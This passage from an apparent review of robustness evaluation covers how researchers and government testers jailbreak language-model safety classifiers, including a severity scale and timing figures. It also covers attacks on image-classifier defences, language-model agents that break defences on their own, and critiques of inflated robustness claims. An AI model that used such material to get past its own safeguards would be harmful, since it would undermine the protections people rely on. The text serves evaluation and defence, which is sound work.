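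The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 at first blocked almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier cut these blocks by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology still goes to the weaker model.

The dispute over the Amazon bypass also showed that the field lacks an equivalent of ε. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Scores depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could discover the method. A common scale would make reports easier to compare, though scoring requires judgement and measures the harm of a successful attack rather than its likelihood.

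### Outside checks

Government testers have had access to several versions of these classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* acknowledges that they found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) states that the institute's team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

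Jailbreaks have become slower to find in some areas. Between two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Protection is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the improvement to investment in particular safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models.

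## Newer tests, and recent claims that still await them

Government testers concentrate on leading language models, so most defences for image classifiers depend on volunteers to attack them. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to make these attacks easier to run or more informative. Most of their methods rely on gradients, so they work best on ordinary adversarially trained networks and help less with layered defences, whose reported figures are more often in doubt.

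### Finding the smallest change that works

AutoAttack tests whether an attack succeeds within one fixed limit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, look instead for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change found for image x, robust accuracy at any limit ε is the share of the n test images with a larger d:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

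A single run therefore gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε. Suppose d is 0, 3, 7, 9 and 14 brightness levels for five images, where 0 means that the network gets the unaltered image wrong. Clean accuracy is then 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255. An attack can miss the smallest change, so the curve is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

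Scionis and colleagues assembled seven search methods. One is a version of APGD that tightens its own limit after each success and widens it after each failure. Most of the methods can restart from five random points, and all can aim at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The smallest change that any of these runs finds for each image gives the tightest available curve, the "attack frontier". Running everything takes too long for routine use, so they choose a cheaper set of attacks like this:

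1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each attack, calculate how much closer the set would come to the frontier if that attack received more queries. (A query is one forward or backward pass through the network.)
3. Divide each gain by the number of extra queries, and make the change with the highest result.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no change helps.

For example, suppose 400 more queries for one attack would bring the set 0.8 percentage points closer, and 100 more for another would bring it 0.3 points closer. The second attack gets its queries first because it gains 0.003 points per query, compared with 0.002 for the first.

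The measure of closeness compares areas under curves:

$$\mathrm{AOI} = \frac{a\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{a\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

AOI stands for attack optimality index, a for clean accuracy, and ε₀ for the limit at which the frontier reaches zero. A is the area under the set's curve and A* the area under the frontier. With a = 0.9, ε₀ = 20 levels, A = 5.5 and A* = 5, the index is 12.5/13, or 96%. A score of 100% means the set found everything the full collection found, but even the full collection may have missed the smallest changes that exist.

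Scionis and colleagues chose their sets using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each. They offer sets for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger set extends the one before it, so a tester can stop early and resume later.

### How the new sets compare with AutoAttack

The table shows the number of test networks, out of 13, on which the 12,000-query set did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last column gives the average difference in robust accuracy at the usual limit, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

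| Norm | Whole curve | At the usual ε | Average difference at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest improvement was on an ImageNet network under ℓ2 changes, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the new set left 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack did slightly better at the usual limit, even though it used at most about 6,700 queries per image on these networks.

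The whole-curve comparison may favour the new sets a little. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below such a line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. This could matter under ℓ∞, where many of the differences are only a few tenths of a point.

Across all 30 networks, many of them from RobustBench, a different collection of attacks with up to 12,000 queries per image never lowered AutoAttack's figure by more than half a point at the usual ℓ∞ limit. This is further outside evidence that the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks hold.

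The method is less suitable for layered defences because all its attacks follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't faithfully test defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and which exposed the weakness of the neural-ODE layer.

### Ranking by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues also rank defences without choosing an ε. For each image, they compare how large a change it took to make each network in the collection fail, and they use the largest of these changes to build a "defence frontier". A network's score, the defence optimality index, is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier.

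The index can change the order of the top networks. At 8/255, the two leading CIFAR-10 networks in the collection each have a robust accuracy of about 68%, and the third has about 67%. But the third network ranks first on the index, with 87.7% against 83.8% and 83.7%, because it is more robust to changes of other sizes. Under ℓ2 it ranks only 16th of 20. A network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together ranks third under ℓ1 but 15th under ℓ∞, so broader training hasn't produced an all-round leader here.

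The curve is more useful than the index. The index averages over the whole range, so it also counts resistance to changes large enough to alter what the picture shows, and a network's score depends on which others are in the collection. With the curves, a user can compare two defences at the sizes of change that matter to them. A test with fewer queries can also settle some comparisons early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an older one's after 12,000, more queries from the same set can only lower the new defence's curve further. A stronger attack could still lower the older defence's curve.

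### What the path of an attack can show

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives a simple example of two networks that look alike at one perturbation limit and very different at another. Durgule trained a small classifier in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and attacked each version using PGD with 20 steps and three restarts. A limit of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels.

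| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule mainly asked whether the course of an attack reveals how robust a network is. For 3,000 images per network, Durgule recorded the loss at every step, the agreement between successive gradients, and the step at which the label first changed. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were very similar, with final values only 0.052 apart. Durgule concludes that such curves don't reliably distinguish levels of robustness, but that the number of steps before failure does.

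The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The published loss curves are for a limit of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only about two points, so one would expect similar curves. The 60-point difference appears at 0.2. At 0.1, roughly 85% and 89% of the images that the two networks originally got right survive the attack, so the time to failure can't show a large difference in survival either.

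At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2, yet the second network was more robust. A smooth, steady attack is therefore poor evidence that a network is robust, although researchers sometimes present it as reassurance. The study covers one small architecture and doesn't include AutoAttack.

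### Looking for masking before the attack

Talluri's testing tool, AUTO-ART, which produced the multi-norm results described earlier, also tries to detect gradient masking before it runs the full set of attacks. It measures three things and raises a warning if at least two exceed their thresholds:

- the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the image, with a threshold of 0.1;
- the gap between the results of white-box and black-box attacks, with a threshold of 0.15;
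- how much the gradient changes when the image receives a little random noise, with a threshold of 0.1.

Talluri reports that the check detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking (92%). Without the gradient length, it detected eight. But Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length to reach at least 92% on those 12 cases, so the figure doesn't predict performance on new defences. The abstract instead describes the 92% as the share of warnings that were correct. The results don't give a false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how often a warning would be right.

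The first measurement is also misleading for several defences covered earlier, because it counts long gradients as a sign of trouble, whereas MeanSparse's flat band, the neural-ODE layer and extreme overconfidence all make gradients shorter. Such a defence would pass the first check and would trigger a warning only if it failed both of the others. The gap between white-box and black-box attacks is a better-founded signal.

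AUTO-ART's other quick check, the robustness diagnostic index, doesn't use an attack at all. It compares the average distance between classes in the network's last features with the average spread within a class:

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

With distances of 10 and 3, the index is 0.7. Across ten RobustBench networks, it ranked 42 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order as robust accuracy did, and took about 12 seconds per network, compared with 360 for AutoAttack. However, all ten were adversarially trained, with robust accuracies from 43% to 71%. A network without such training can separate the classes very well on unaltered images and still have no robustness, so the index might give it a high score. The index could help someone decide which networks to test first, but it can't replace the test.

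### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take skilled people a long time, which is one reason so many figures are still untested. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work on their own. They built an agent, a language model that can write and run code in repeated attempts, and had it attack both simplified defences, similar to homework exercises, and defences in their original research code.

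| Agent's language model | Textbook-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 75% | 13% |
| Stronger model | 54% | 21% |

The stronger model did better on real code and worse on the exercises, so success on exercises is a poor guide to practical ability. Talluri attributes the gap to complicated libraries, differences between software versions and dependence on a particular computing environment, which exercises usually lack. The figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do, because language models have become much better at programming since then.

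An agent that breaks only one real defence in five could still be useful, because its successes are easy to check. A person can run the saved images through the original defence, as Zhang and colleagues did for CrossMax. An agent's failure is much less informative, because most of the defences these agents couldn't break may have survived only because their code was hard to work with.

### A result that depended on one line of code

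Sometimes a defence looks robust only because of a mistake in its test. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence from a paper accepted by a leading computer-security conference. Its designers reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits when pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could be changed by up to 0.5.

No classifier can achieve that. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey square. The classifier has to give that square a single label, which is right for only about one digit in ten, so any correct test would have found an accuracy of about 10% at most.

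Another warning sign in the paper was that, on one test, the defence was more accurate under attack (94%) than on unaltered images (83%). Its designers said it improved accuracy by removing noise from the input. But if that were the reason, leaving the images unaltered would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

Carlini then found a mistake in the test code. The defence transforms each image before classifying it, and the code had wrapped this transformation in BPDA. Carlini changed one line to remove the wrapper, which let the attack follow the transformation's own gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

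The designers replied that they had released incomplete code. Their new version included a rounding step that the paper hadn't described. This time the attack did need BPDA, which the test had left out. Carlini added it with another one-line change and broke the defence again. A third version, with changes to about 300 lines, also failed once Carlini disabled a single line.

The designers argued that the missing details weren't essential to their method and that the paper had lacked space for them. Carlini replied that if the defence needs a component to resist attack, the paper should describe it, and if it doesn't, the defence should have survived the first attack. Each repair also produced a new defence whose robustness nobody had measured, so the paper's original figures didn't apply to it. The verdict on the published claim is "lowered", to 0%.

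The first mistake was to use BPDA where it did harm, and the second was to omit it where the attack required it. Readers need to know which components BPDA replaced and whether that made the attack stronger or weaker, not just that it was used.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

A more recent claim is that of *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, the work on oscillators mentioned earlier, by Habibi, Ziu and colleagues. Each oscillator in their network is an arrow of length 1. At every step, the image and the neighbouring oscillators pull the arrow towards new directions, and the network then restores its length:

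$$x \leftarrow \frac{x + \gamma\,\Delta x}{\|x + \gamma\,\Delta x\|}, \qquad \Delta x = \Omega x + \mathrm{Proj}_x\Big(y + \sum_j J_j x_j\Big)$$

Here y is the pull from the image, the xⱼ are the neighbours, and the learned weights J set how strongly each neighbour pulls. Ω makes the arrow rotate by itself, γ is the step size, and Proj removes the part of the pull that lies along the arrow. Suppose an arrow points right, at (1, 0), with no rotation of its own, γ = 1 and a total pull of (0.5, 0.5). The projection leaves (0, 0.5). Adding this to the arrow and rescaling gives (0.89, 0.45), a turn of about 27 degrees.

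The idea is that if an attacker disturbs an arrow, its neighbours pull it back into line. The network has three blocks of oscillators with three steps each. It first learns to predict the features of one altered view of a picture, such as a cropped or recoloured version, from another. It then trains on labelled images in the usual way.

Habibi and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 86.81% and a robust accuracy of 76.63% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. That robust accuracy would be higher than the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network, and they estimate that their training used 358 times less computation than that network's. On CIFAR-100, they report a robust accuracy of 50.44%. No outside group has tested these figures by attacking the network, but the paper contains enough detail for a fairly thorough check.

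### Checking the claim

The threat model is clear: changes of up to 8/255 under ℓ∞, made by an attacker who knows the network but not the random starting positions of its oscillators. It's the same limit as in RobustBench's main table, though the test is different. These are the results of all four attacks:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Oscillator network alone | With predictive pretraining |
|---|---|---|
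| AutoAttack, randomised mode | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| PGD with 100 steps | not reported | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | not reported | 81.81% |
| Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

The last row matters most because its adversarial examples, made on a different network without any use of the defended one, did more damage than attacks with full access to it. This is a classic symptom of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack, a black-box attack, was weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected without gradient masking, but that result doesn't cancel the evidence from the stronger transfer attack. They acknowledge that better adaptive attacks might lower the figure.

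Since a defence must withstand every attack, the result for this network should be at most about 70.6%, not 76.6%. This correction requires no new experiment, and it removes the claimed lead over adversarial training. Scoring each image by its worst result across all four attacks would probably lower the figure further, but the paper doesn't report this.

The next thing to check is whether a useful gradient passes through every layer. The oscillator steps are differentiable, so an attacker doesn't need BPDA just to get a gradient. Habibi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 79.80% after 10 PGD steps to 76.10% after 100, which they take as a sign that the gradients are informative. The drop shows that the gradients carry some information, but it can't show that they lead to most of the adversarial examples, and the transferred images suggest that they don't.

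When Habibi and colleagues let each arrow turn in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, while robust accuracy fell from 76.63% to 0.03%. They suggest that two dimensions force the oscillators into tighter agreement, which an attacker can't easily disturb. Another possibility is that the four-dimensional network just has gradients that are easier to follow. An outsider could run a sharper test by making adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network and trying them on the two-dimensional one. If many of them worked, gradient masking would be the better explanation.

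Randomness seems to matter little. Results from five separately trained networks had a standard deviation of only 0.76 points, though training may be less stable than this small spread implies. Two other runs with identical listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In a further experiment, a version with fixed starting positions and slightly different training settings scored 76.81%. Because that version makes no random choices, standard AutoAttack would be a suitable first test for it, but the paper gives only its score under the randomised protocol.

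The remaining comparison is with the base model, the oscillator network without predictive pretraining. Under AutoAttack's randomised mode, the pretraining appears to add 11.65 points. Using the lowest reported figure for each network, the gain is 5.6 points, from 64.98% to 70.59%, and on the transferred images alone it is only 3.5 points. The base network's 64.98% also needs to be tested with an attack by outside researchers. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained without adversarial examples scored 0.31% in the same test, so nearly all the claimed robustness has to come from the oscillators.
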